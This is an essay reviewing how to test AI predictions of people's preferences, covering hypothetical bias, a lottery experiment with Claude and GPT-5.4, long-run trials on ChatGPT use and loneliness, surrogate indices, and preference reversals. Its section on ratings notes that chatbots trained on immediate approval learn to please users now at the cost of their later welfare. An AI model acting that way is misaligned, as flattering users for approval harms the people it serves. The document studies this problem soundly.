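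Few owners would let a random draw settle how they replace their accounting software. Real stakes also require an option that someone can deliver. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) note in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* that companies often ask hypothetical questions about new products for this reason. The same problem would arise if an AI system proposed something nobody has built yet.

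### What people say they would pay

The main evidence that stakes matter is hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. In *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) reviewed more than 500 articles and conducted a meta-analysis of 131 studies. On average, people said they would spend about twice as much as they spent in more realistic conditions. Hu said this could be an underestimate, because the "real" purchases also took place in experiments, where people may know that someone is watching (Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*).

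Other meta-analyses also find that people overstate what they would pay, but their estimates of how much vary. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, also puts the overstatement at a factor of two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, which covers 159 comparisons from 50 papers, puts it at a factor of 3.2. Schmidt and Bijmolt found an average overstatement of only 21% in 115 comparisons for consumer products and services, and in 16 of those comparisons people paid more than they had said they would.

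Much of the difference probably comes from what people were valuing. The bias is especially severe for public goods such as environmental protection, for which Fitzgerald reports overstatements of 35% to 200% in meta-analyses. People rarely buy a cleaner coastline, so they have little experience valuing one, and supporting it in a survey makes them look generous without spending anything. Extreme results also affect the averages. Schmidt and Bijmolt excluded two outliers, including a study in which people said they would pay $109 for something they valued at $12 when the money was real.

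The bias varies among ordinary products too. Schmidt and Bijmolt estimate that direct questions about price overstate real payments by 9% for everyday items and by 28% for specialty goods, which people put unusual effort into finding. If someone exaggerates more about some things than others, her answers can also put her options in the wrong order, whereas a constant exaggeration would preserve the order of her preferences.

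Even a modest bias could mislead an AI agent that spends someone's money. Suppose a traveller tells her booking assistant that she would pay up to $200 extra for a direct flight. If she overstates by 21%, her real limit is about $165, and if she overstates by a factor of two, it is $100. In either case, an assistant that pays $190 extra has followed her instructions but bought a flight she would have turned down.

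Having people choose between products instead of naming a price isn't enough to remove the bias if nothing is at stake. Marketing researchers often show people several products that differ in price and other features, ask which they would buy, and work out from the answers what each person would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that this method overstated real payments by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did, although many marketing researchers had expected it to be more accurate because it resembles shopping. Studies that infer preferences from hypothetical choices, such as the choices between rental homes in the work on introspection, also lack the advantages of real stakes.

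### Can better questions close the gap?

Perhaps the best argument against insisting on real stakes is that researchers can reduce the bias by changing how they ask. Crane reports that in Penn and Hu's meta-analysis, warning participants that people tend to overstate, and asking them not to, reduced the bias by 41%. Emphasising that honest answers were important and valuable reduced it by 95%. Asking people how certain they were of each answer reduced it by 99%, presumably because researchers could then discount the uncertain answers.

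If those figures hold up, a well-designed survey can estimate what a group would pay almost as well as a real sale. But the corrections apply to the group's average. If half the people in a survey overstate by $10 and the other half understate by $10, the average is right even though every answer is wrong. A preference prediction is about one person, so a method that corrects the average may not help in scoring it.

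Real stakes don't always change the average answer. In an earlier version of the paper on hypothetical stakes, Fitzgerald (2024) lists studies that found no significant difference between real and hypothetical choices. One compared how many safe options people chose in a series of lottery questions, and another pooled estimates of how heavily people discount money they will receive later. Some journals and large surveys have become more open to hypothetical questions.

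Fitzgerald thinks economists should keep using real stakes anyway, because most experiments measure the effect of a change, and that effect can depend on stakes even when the average response doesn't. Suppose people say they would pay $4 for a jar of honey and do pay $4. Adding a sustainability label might raise what they say to $5 without changing what they pay, and a test without the label wouldn't reveal this. In data from three experiments that varied both the stakes and something else, the effect of stakes on the average response was often a poor predictor of their effect on the difference between conditions, and sometimes had the opposite sign. The same problem can arise when comparing two AI advisers. If one adviser's customers say they would pay more for its recommendations, we need real payments to know whether they would.

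Real stakes may also make answers less noisy, which matters more for individuals than for averages. Fitzgerald cites a survey of 31 studies by Smith and Walker (1993), in which answers were almost always closer to what theory predicted when the stakes were real. But researchers have measured noise in different ways and have seldom tested whether the differences could be due to chance.

Some evidence also goes against the idea. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* describes an online experiment in which 1,195 people decided how to split money with someone else, and their answers varied less when the money was hypothetical. In a separate study of 299 people, though, many who received standard hypothetical instructions still expected to be paid. Some of the studies that found no effect of stakes may therefore have compared real stakes with stakes that participants believed were real.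 The difference is clearer when a task requires work. Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026) found in *Real incentives really matter* that hypothetical rewards increased effort only slightly, far less than real rewards did.

### Thirteen lotteries and two AI agents

Most of this research is about prices, and it leaves open whether an AI system predicts people better from their choices or from what they say they want. Ellis and Huang tested this in the lottery experiment described earlier. Between February and April 2026, they recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 296 finished. They excluded six whose written instructions contained no useful information and 23 who had pasted text into theirs, which left 267.

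The first round had 13 pairs of lotteries, shown with figures such as the average payment and the chance of winning the top prize. Two pairs were easy because one lottery was clearly better or paid much more on average. Five were hard, and six tested for well-known inconsistencies in how people treat risk. Participants could look back at their choices while writing their instructions for the AI, and they had to spend at least a minute on the instructions.

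In the second round, participants chose one option from each of 13 new pairs similar to the first set. Claude tried to match each person's choices twice, once knowing only their first-round choices and once knowing only their instructions.

The AI's choices could affect what people earned. Ellis and Huang prepared four sets of second-round decisions for each participant: her own, those of the AI that had seen her choices, those of the AI that had read her instructions, and those of whichever AI she had picked to represent her. They randomly drew one set, then one decision from it, and played the lottery chosen in that decision for her bonus. She therefore had a reason to choose carefully and write clear instructions. Participants earned $12 on average, including $5 for finishing, and took about 27 minutes.

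The researchers did not tell participants that their second-round choices would serve as the benchmark for the AI. Otherwise, someone who had written that she always avoids risk might have picked the safer lottery to be consistent with her instructions, even if she wanted the other one, and the AI would have appeared more accurate than it was. Developers who ran this check routinely would find it hard to hide how the choices are used, and people who know that their choices are used to grade an assistant may choose differently to help it or make it fail.

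| Basis for the prediction | Match rate |
|---|---|
| AI told nothing about the person | 65% |
| AI given the person's written instructions | 71% |
| AI given instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| AI given the person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Instructions added six points over knowing nothing about the person, and choices added nine. The difference between the two was statistically significant (p < .001).

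The economic model assumes that the value of winning x dollars is

u(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ),

where a higher ρ means a stronger dislike of risk. It averages these values over each lottery's possible prizes and predicts that the person will usually take the lottery with the higher average, while allowing for some random error. The researchers estimated ρ separately for each person from her 13 choices. The model did as well as Claude, since the one-point difference was not statistically significant. For simple lotteries, the advantage seems to come from having the choices and not from anything special about how the AI uses them.

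Choices from just two of the hard pairs, or two of the pairs that tested for inconsistencies, were enough for the AI to perform as well as it did with written instructions. Two easy pairs brought it only to 68%. Almost everyone makes the same choice in an easy pair, so that choice reveals little about the person. For the same reason, correctly predicting a choice that nearly everyone would make is no evidence that a system understands a particular person.

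### What went wrong with the instructions

The 73% match rate for Claude's instructions shows that words can convey attitudes to risk, so the limits of language don't explain the trouble participants had. Participants had the same directions as Claude but wrote an average of 239 characters, compared with Claude's 1,546. The words "highest" and "chance" were five times as common in their instructions, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as common in Claude's. This fits Ellis and Huang's explanation that people have trouble articulating their preferences. But the same result could occur if people hadn't noticed the pattern in their own choices, or didn't think a small bonus was worth another five minutes of writing. The experiment can't fully separate these possibilities.

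AI systems don't always write good instructions, either. When the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, its instructions led to a match rate of 71%, no better than the participants' own. When GPT-5.4 used Claude's instructions instead, the match rate was 74%. So the quality of the instructions affected the match rate more than which model used them.

The AI that saw choices did better for 46% of participants, the AI that read instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The gap was larger among people whose choices departed from expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, many people choose a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. This violates the theory because dividing both chances by four shouldn't change which lottery is better.

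The first round could reveal up to four inconsistencies of this type, and three-quarters of participants showed at least one. For each additional inconsistency, the match rate was 4.1 points lower for instructions and 2.6 points lower for choices. Among people with none, there was no significant gap. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who depart from the theory have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Some of these people may also have chosen erratically, which would make them harder to predict by any method.

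### People could not tell which agent knew them better

Before the second round, participants decided whether the agent that saw their choices or the one that read their instructions would represent them. Excluding participants for whom the two agents tied, 56% picked the agent that later predicted them better. That is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing (p = .133), although a sample of this size could miss a slight ability to pick the better agent.

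Most people were trying to pick the better agent. The researchers later asked them how many choices each agent would get right, and their answers showed that 82% had delegated to the one they expected to do at least as well as the other. But these expectations were often inaccurate. People who picked the agent given their instructions thought it would do better, when on average it did worse. Those who picked the agent given their choices were right on average that it would do better, but they greatly overestimated its lead. Letting an overseer decide whether a system should learn from her words or her behaviour therefore relies on another introspective judgment, which is probably not very good.

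An AI given both kinds of evidence still has to decide which to follow when they conflict. For about a quarter of the second-round questions, a person's choices and her instructions led Claude to different predictions. When given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of those cases, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicting cases. So two assistants with the same information about someone could act differently on her behalf because of how their developers trained them.

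### How far the lottery result goes

With 13 choices per person, three percentage points is about two more correct predictions for every five people. That isn't enough to justify ignoring what people say. We also don't know how close 74% is to the best possible score, since people don't always answer the same question the same way twice.

The comparison also favoured choices in one respect, because the benchmark was itself a set of choices. If someone has a habit that she would disown on reflection, an AI that copies the habit matches her choices more often than one that follows her stated principles. A higher match rate therefore does not show that the AI has understood what she wants, which is harder to judge when her choices reflect poor self-control or a misunderstanding of the procedure.

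The theory behind paying participants for one randomly chosen decision gives less assurance of honest choices here than it does with fruit and shoes. Healy points out that when the options are themselves lotteries, people who depart from expected utility theory and treat the whole experiment as one large gamble may do better by choosing dishonestly. Many of these participants did depart from expected utility theory. The problem disappears if they considered each pair separately, which seems likely but isn't certain.

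Lotteries are also unusually easy to present. Participants could see every prize and its probability, the sums were small, and they made both sets of choices within about half an hour. The second set was designed to resemble the first. By contrast, the owner of the publishing house may have approved hundreds of invoices but never replaced an accounting system, so even a complete record of her spending might give an AI nothing comparable to learn from. Her choice between Plan A and Plan B would be real and have high stakes, but she would make it only once, after the AI had given its advice.

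## The case for tracking long-run outcomes

People mostly want things for the sake of what follows from them, which is a good reason to score a preference prediction by what happens to the person over the weeks or years after she acts on it. The publishing house owner's firm, for example, will use the software for years. If the firm pays its authors on time and the accounts staff stay, it will hardly matter what she said she wanted in the first week, or how much she would have paid to finish in a weekend.

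### What ratings and choices miss

In *Position*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue by comparing chatbots with people we trust. A good parent doesn't give a child candy at every request, and a good mentor doesn't praise every idea. We value them partly because they will displease us now to help us later. Training on immediate ratings instead rewards a chatbot for pleasing us now. The researchers want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated on later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress toward the user's goals.

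Hindsight ratings would catch some of the difference, but they can miss effects that build up slowly. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Such a specialist could look back on any single day and correctly say that the AI had helped, and she might pay to keep using it. Someone would have to measure her skills over many months to detect the loss.

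The timing of a signal can matter as much as its content. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a person who brings up signs of poor mental health ten times in one conversation with a person who does so once a week for ten weeks. The single conversation may reflect curiosity about the topic, while the weekly pattern is more worrying.

Tracking also spares people from having to connect an outcome with its cause. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes instead of calling her mother will probably still rate the recipes highly a month later. If she has become lonelier, she may never connect that with the recipes, so her rating won't reflect it, but regular measurements of her loneliness could.

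### What there is to track

Some outcomes leave records that don't depend on what a person says about herself, but most have a side that only she can report.

| Outcome | Possible records | What still needs self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Test results, hospital visits | Pain, mood, how rested she feels |
| Money | Earnings, debts, late payments | Whether she worries about money |
| Relationships | Calls, meetings, shared activities | Loneliness, feeling supported |
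| Feelings | Few | Almost everything |
| Continued use | Logs | Whether she is glad she uses it |

Mitchell and colleagues describe self-report as the main source of evidence about mental states in the behavioural sciences. Some researchers have language models estimate self-report scores from what people write. These estimates can miss low mood that a person never mentions, and Mitchell and colleagues consider them weak approximations.

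Self-reports of feelings are less prone to the problem that the checks were meant to avoid, because reporting a present feeling is easier than reporting what one wants. To say how anxious she has been this week, the owner doesn't have to imagine life under two plans, compare them, or work out why she prefers one. Even Nisbett and Wilson, who doubted people's explanations of their own judgments, thought people know their feelings better than an observer does.

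Reports of feelings are also hard to compare between people, since one person's 4 out of 5 may be another person's 3. It is safer to look at how each person's answers change. Participants can also guess what a study is about and answer accordingly, which is harder to correct for.

Continued use is the easiest outcome to record and perhaps the most misleading. Denton and colleagues point out that online platforms made a similar change to their recommender systems, which choose what people see. The platforms realised that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests and began to optimise for long-term value, but mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back. People also keep coming back to things that are bad for them. Anderson and colleagues add that users may sometimes be better off using the assistant less.

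### Two weeks without ChatGPT

A 2026 trial found a downside of using AI assistants that ratings of individual answers would probably have missed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any device.

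Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = .028). If loneliness follows a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. Two weeks after the trial, when participants were free to use AI again, the 14-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely (p = .016). Emotional state and broader measures of well-being did not change significantly at either point.

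Few of these people used ChatGPT for company, and about 84% said they used it most often for productivity. During the trial, the 14-day group reported more in-person contact and more social support, with no significant change in the time they spent working. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% described turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 42% had noticed little or no change, which suggests that many wouldn't have reported any social harm from using ChatGPT if someone had simply asked them.

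This is good evidence for tracking, because these participants had chosen to use ChatGPT every day and presumably liked its answers. But the effect is small, participants knew which group they were in, and loneliness was self-reported. The researchers had preregistered loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses, and didn't adjust the p-value for testing both. They had planned the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, so the results for emotional state don't rule out a small change.

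Dropout was also uneven. 86% of the 14-day group completed the end-of-trial survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but such adjustments can't fully correct for unrecorded reasons for dropping out. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly those who had become less lonely, the real effect would be smaller than the estimate.

The trial also shows why records are useful alongside self-report. Two weeks after it ended, people in the 14-day group reported using AI less than the others did, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT logs, logged use did not differ significantly between the groups. The logs covered only one assistant and about half the sample, so both results could be accurate. Still, someone with only the survey would have been too confident that people had changed their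 habits.

### Advice that people followed

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's lives improve when they like an AI system's advice and act on it. Their study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, was done for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, the researchers had 2,302 people in the UK each talk to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies or interests.

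When the researchers contacted participants again two to three weeks later, about 95% responded. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed a hobby, but by the follow-up there was no detectable difference.

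A favourable impression of advice is therefore weak evidence that it will help. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above top-voted Reddit replies on effectiveness and warmth, but they judged it before anyone had followed it. The two studies used different conversations, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that advice can impress experts and persuade users without measurably affecting well-being.

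The trial by Luettgau and colleagues also shows how easy it is to credit an AI with an improvement it didn't cause. Among people who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more on the well-being score than those who didn't. In the hobby group, the same gap was 0.17. A company with data from only the first group could advertise the 0.11 gap as a benefit of its advice. But people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is about. Or some people may tend to give positive answers.

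The same mistake can make an AI look harmful. In each group, roughly 6% to 8% of people showed a clinically meaningful worsening on short questionnaires about depression and anxiety. The rates were very similar for people who had received personal advice and people who had talked about hobbies, but if we looked only at the advice group, we might blame the chatbot.

At the follow-up, the researchers also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" To answer, a person has to know how she feels, what caused the feeling, and how she would have felt otherwise. People who had followed advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, and the gap was almost identical in the two groups. If the company had used this question as its outcome measure, it would have repeated the error it was trying to avoid.

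The trial covered a single conversation with a 2024 model, and a few weeks is too short for most career advice to produce results. Some participants could also have benefited a great deal without much effect on the average. Because the control group talked to an AI too, the trial doesn't show whether either conversation was better than none.

### Choosing the comparison group

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study that makes that last problem clearer, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI system about relationships every day for five days. For one group, the system had no personal information about them. For another, it had summaries of their earlier conversations, and for a third, it had a profile based on a survey they had completed.

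Users' feelings of closeness to the AI rose by about 0.15 points per day, at about the same rate in all three groups, though many people expect personalisation to make users feel closer. Ratings of the system's competence and usefulness also rose at about the same rate in each group. Users became more willing to take its advice too, though the group with survey profiles started lower and caught up somewhat. A company that gave everyone the version with memory would have seen the same rise in closeness and could easily have credited the memory.

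Personalisation did affect how much people disclosed. The number of personal details in their messages rose faster when the system remembered earlier conversations, but their own ratings of how much they had disclosed didn't differ. This is another case where records showed a difference that self-reports didn't.

Because every group used an AI, the study can't separate the effect of repeated AI use from the effect of answering the same survey five days in a row. After the study, people in two of the groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice. That would be an important harm if the AI caused it, but testing this would require a group that completed the surveys without an AI.

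Researchers therefore have to choose a comparison that fits the claim. They need the same assistant without memory to test whether memory helps, a similar conversation without the advice to test whether advice helps, and people who go without AI to test whether using it at all is good for people. Even Zhao and colleagues compared 14 days of abstaining with one day of abstaining, which is close to normal use but not the same.

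### From an outcome to a test of a forecast

Suppose the system forecasts that the owner would prefer Plan A, but she insists on Plan B, and two years later the firm is doing badly. The forecast could still be wrong, because book sales may have fallen everywhere and Plan A might have gone even worse. To score the forecast, we need some idea of how the firm would have done under Plan A.

We can't observe how one firm would have done under both plans, but we can estimate the average difference across many firms. Suppose 200 owners all say B when the system forecasts A, and each lets a coin flip decide which plan they get. If the 100 or so firms that got A do better than the others on the outcomes their owners care about, the forecasts were a better guide than the owners' answers, on average. Any particular owner could still be one of those for whom B was better.

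When a small decision comes up repeatedly, researchers can compare outcomes within one person. For example, an assistant could plan someone's meals by its own forecast in some weeks and by her stated wishes in others, in random order, while she reports how she feels each evening. This method doesn't suit rare decisions with lasting effects. A firm replaces its accounting software perhaps once a decade, and the results of the first plan change the conditions for any other.

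The outcome also has to come from the option in the forecast. If the owner chooses A and the vendor sends an inexperienced team, a bad year is evidence about the vendor rather than about A. People may follow only part of a plan. Of the people in the 14-day group who finished the deactivation trial, 81% had gone the full two weeks without AI, and the study by Luettgau and colleagues relied only on participants' own reports that they had followed advice. When many people don't do what the researchers assigned, comparing the groups measures the effect of the assignment, which can be much smaller than the effect of the option itself.

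### Estimating the outcome before it arrives

Waiting two years for results is a serious drawback when companies replace their AI models every few months. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate long-run effects from early measurements, called surrogates. The method needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment in which some people get a new treatment, such as a new AI adviser, and researchers record surrogates such as the number of calls for help in the first month. The second is an older dataset that includes both the surrogates and the long-run outcome, but it doesn't have to record who got which treatment.

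Researchers use the older data to estimate the average long-run outcome for people with particular early measures and background characteristics:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

Here Y is the long-run outcome, S stands for the early measures, X stands for characteristics such as the size of the firm, and E means the average. The result, μ, is the surrogate index. Researchers then calculate it for everyone in the experiment and compare the average in the treated group with the average in the control group. With a single early measure and a straight-line relationship, the estimate reduces to

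long-run effect = γ × (S̄₁ − S̄₀),

where S̄₁ and S̄₀ are the average early measures in the treated and control groups, and γ is how much the long-run outcome rises in the older data for each extra unit of the early measure.

The method depends on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness means that, once we account for background characteristics, treated and untreated people don't differ in ways that affect their outcomes. Random assignment ensures this.
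- Surrogacy means that once we know a person's early measures and background, knowing whether she got the treatment wouldn't improve our prediction of her long-run outcome. In practice, the whole effect has to pass through the early measures.
- Comparability means that the same early measures predict the same long-run outcomes in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the programme raised the employment rate by 6.4 percentage points on average. They used the index to estimate this effect from only the first 18 months of Riverside's employment, earnings and welfare records. In place of an older dataset, they used the full nine years of records from three other parts of the state in the same trial, ignoring who had been assigned to the programme there. The estimate was 6.1 points.

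Assuming that the average effect over the first 18 months would last gives an estimate of 11.7 points, almost twice the true figure, because the programme's benefits faded. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), technology companies often make a similar assumption by treating the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the long-run effect. The index isn't always reliable either. With only three months of data, its estimate of 1.1 points was much too low.

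The method has also worked in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from an index soon became indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing whom to target based directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach.

### How an early gain can predict a later loss

In both cases, the researchers could eventually check the index against the real outcome. Someone evaluating a new AI system can't do that yet, and the surrogacy assumption may fail.

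Suppose a new assistant raises early use by 0.4 units. In older data, each extra unit of early use goes with 0.5 more satisfaction a year later. The index therefore predicts a gain of

0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

But suppose the assistant also takes over tasks that colleagues used to do together, which lowers later satisfaction by 0.3 without affecting early use. The real effect is

0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

The company would release the assistant expecting to make its users happier, but it would make them less happy. The data on early use wouldn't show the harm, because the harm doesn't pass through early use. Researchers can't test for surrogacy with only the two datasets. Athey and colleagues also prove that if an outcome can take any value, the early data can't rule out any long-run effect unless we assume a limit on the size of the direct effect. If we assume the direct effect is between −0.3 and 0.3,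 the true effect in this example could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5.

More early measures can help. Suppose the assistant does harm only by making people lonelier. It raises loneliness by 0.6 units in the first month, and each unit predicts 0.5 less satisfaction. Adding loneliness to the index gives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is correct. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising, where clicks predict purchases until someone designs an ad that attracts clicks from people who don't want the product. Also measuring how long people stay on the website would reduce the error.

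This works only if someone thinks to measure loneliness and the harm appears early enough. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had gone 14 days without AI felt more competent and autonomous than the others at the follow-up, but the groups had not differed significantly when the 14 days ended. An index based on those two weeks could have missed the change.

The 0.5 in the example could also be wrong. Enthusiastic people may use an assistant more in the first month and be more satisfied a year later, whichever assistant they have. If half of the 0.5 reflects enthusiasm, getting people to use the assistant more would produce a gain of only 0.1, even without any direct harm. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden factors like this can lead researchers to overestimate long-run benefits, and that early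 engagement can rise while long-term retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for such cases, though it needs its own assumptions.

Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched real outcomes in several studies. This seems sensible for job training, where programmes change slowly. Building one for AI will be harder, because people's experience with a chatbot from 2024 may be a poor guide to how they will fare with an agent that can run a software migration by itself.

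### Which outcomes count for this person

Even with a perfect record of the owner's next ten years, someone must decide what to look for before the record can show whether the forecast was right. Suppose she publishes poetry at a loss because she loves it. A system that forecasts she will want to keep the poetry list is right about what she wants, even though keeping it lowers the firm's profits. Scoring the system on profit would penalize it for a correct forecast.

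Denton and colleagues say that developers who optimise for long-term welfare must specify whose welfare they mean, over what period, and according to which values. Those choices also affect how we interpret the trials. Giving up ChatGPT reduced loneliness but didn't significantly change emotional state, so whether it worked depends on which outcome matters more. Someone with close friends and a demanding job might reasonably accept a little more loneliness in exchange for an assistant that saves her time.

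A company also risks paternalism if it decides what is good for its users and trains its system to steer them toward it. Anderson and colleagues try to avoid this by making their proposed mode optional. Users would choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks problems through with them, or challenges them, and they could always overrule it. That protects their freedom to choose, but developers would still need to decide which outcomes to reward.

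For a preference prediction, the most defensible approach is to have the person choose the outcomes and their weights before anyone knows the results. Suppose that, compared with B, Plan A would improve on-time payments to authors by 0.4 standard deviations but lower the contentment of the accounts staff by 0.6. If the owner puts a weight of w on payments and 1 − w on contentment, A is better for her when

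0.4w > 0.6(1 − w),

which means when w is greater than 0.6. So whether the system was right to forecast A depends on whether she cares enough about payments, and no amount of tracking can supply that number.

She has to introspect to report her weights, but that may be easier than choosing a plan. She doesn't need to know anything about accounting software to say how much she cares about paying authors on time. In Morris and colleagues' study of rental homes, people reported their weights quite accurately when they could see a list of the attributes.

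Her weights may also change. Mitchell and colleagues note that people's goals can shift considerably over months of using AI, but evaluations usually assume they stay fixed. The owner might adapt to whatever she got, or the system might influence what she cares about. If she puts a weight of 0.7 on payments when she signs and 0.5 two years later, then on the same records Plan A is better by her original weights and Plan B is better by her current ones.

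## The case that there is no settled preference to find

The owner's weights might change over two years, but she may also have had no weights at all until someone asked for them. If she had never weighed late payments to authors against unhappy accounts staff, 0.7 may have been the first number that seemed reasonable. Psychologists call such preferences constructed, because people form them while answering, from whatever comes to mind. A forecast could still be wrong about what she would say, but not about what she wanted before the question, because she didn't yet want anything in particular. Developers would therefore learn less from an AI system's mistakes about its overseers.

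### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people choose one option and then put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets that were worth almost the same on average, such as these:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Loss | Average result |
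|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Big-prize bet | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

The 173 male students in their first experiment chose the safer bet about half the time. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Whenever they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of them (73%) set a higher price on the one they had turned down. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but setting a higher price on the safer one, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

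The students weren't indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and when they chose the safer bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 if they didn't. Random error doesn't explain the pattern either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which people have one true ranking and sometimes misreport it. No version fit. Under the closest version, the two kinds of reversal would have been equally common, but one kind made up 42.5% of responses and the other 3.1%.

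No money was at stake in that experiment, so the researchers had another 14 students play the bets for money. They used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure for prices and explained at length why it was in the students' interest to answer honestly. They collected every choice and price three times, reminding students of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least once. The researchers then tried to persuade these 11 to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after seeing how someone could exploit them. Suppose a student prefers the safer bet but values it at $4 and the big-prize bet at $5. A dealer can sell him the big-prize bet for $5, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $4. The student has lost a dollar, and the dealer can start again. The last two students refused to change anything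 and said their answers reflected how they felt.

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports the same result from the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where 44 people, including seven local dealers, completed the game with their own money. Players chose the safer bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they put a higher price on the big-prize bet. When they chose the big-prize bet, they priced the safer one higher only 10% of the time.

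Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the prize and adjust downward, but not far enough. People comparing two bets have no such starting point, and they give the odds more weight. People can be rewarded for honest answers under either method, so raising the stakes won't settle which answer is the real preference. A system that predicts people will prefer the safer bet is right when scored against their choices but often wrong when scored against their prices. Similarly, the owner could sign for Plan A and still put a higher value on Plan B when asked about each plan separately.

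### Prices from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people know roughly what a product is worth to them. They asked 55 business students about six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, a student first said whether she would buy it at an arbitrary price, the last two digits of her social security number in dollars. She then stated the most she would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

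Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The other products showed the same pattern. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Anchoring on an irrelevant number had shifted the overall level of the prices, but their order was still sensible.

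The students may have been influenced by the anchor because they hadn't tried the products, so Ariely and colleagues tested whether anchors also affect people who have experienced what they are pricing. They played 132 people an unpleasant sound, then asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. They then asked for the lowest payment each person would accept, and paid people to listen when the procedure called for it. The 10-cent group wanted 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group wanted 60 cents. The gap had not narrowed after nine rounds. An anchor still had an effect when the sounds were ten times as long and the stakes were correspondingly higher.

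Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, that an anchor can determine where in the range their first answer falls, and that this answer then becomes a precedent for later ones. In a further experiment, each person heard three different sounds, paired with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. By the third sound everyone had seen all three anchors, but those who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, while those who started at 90 cents asked for 63.

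This is a serious problem for anyone who takes consistent behaviour as proof of a settled preference. An AI system could learn from the prices a customer has given and predict her next one very accurately, even if those prices mostly reflect an accident that happened before her first answer.

But the size of the effect is in doubt. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried the same kind of anchor and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries, so the threefold difference in keyboard prices is probably not typical. The preference reversals are stronger evidence that the preferences people express depend on how they are asked.

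### Ratings of AI answers

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to the ratings developers use to train AI systems. An overseer may have a clear view about which of two travel plans is easier to follow and no view about how harmful a borderline political answer is, but has to rate both. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that many people answer survey questions they have no opinion on, and that their answers can look almost random when someone asks again months later.

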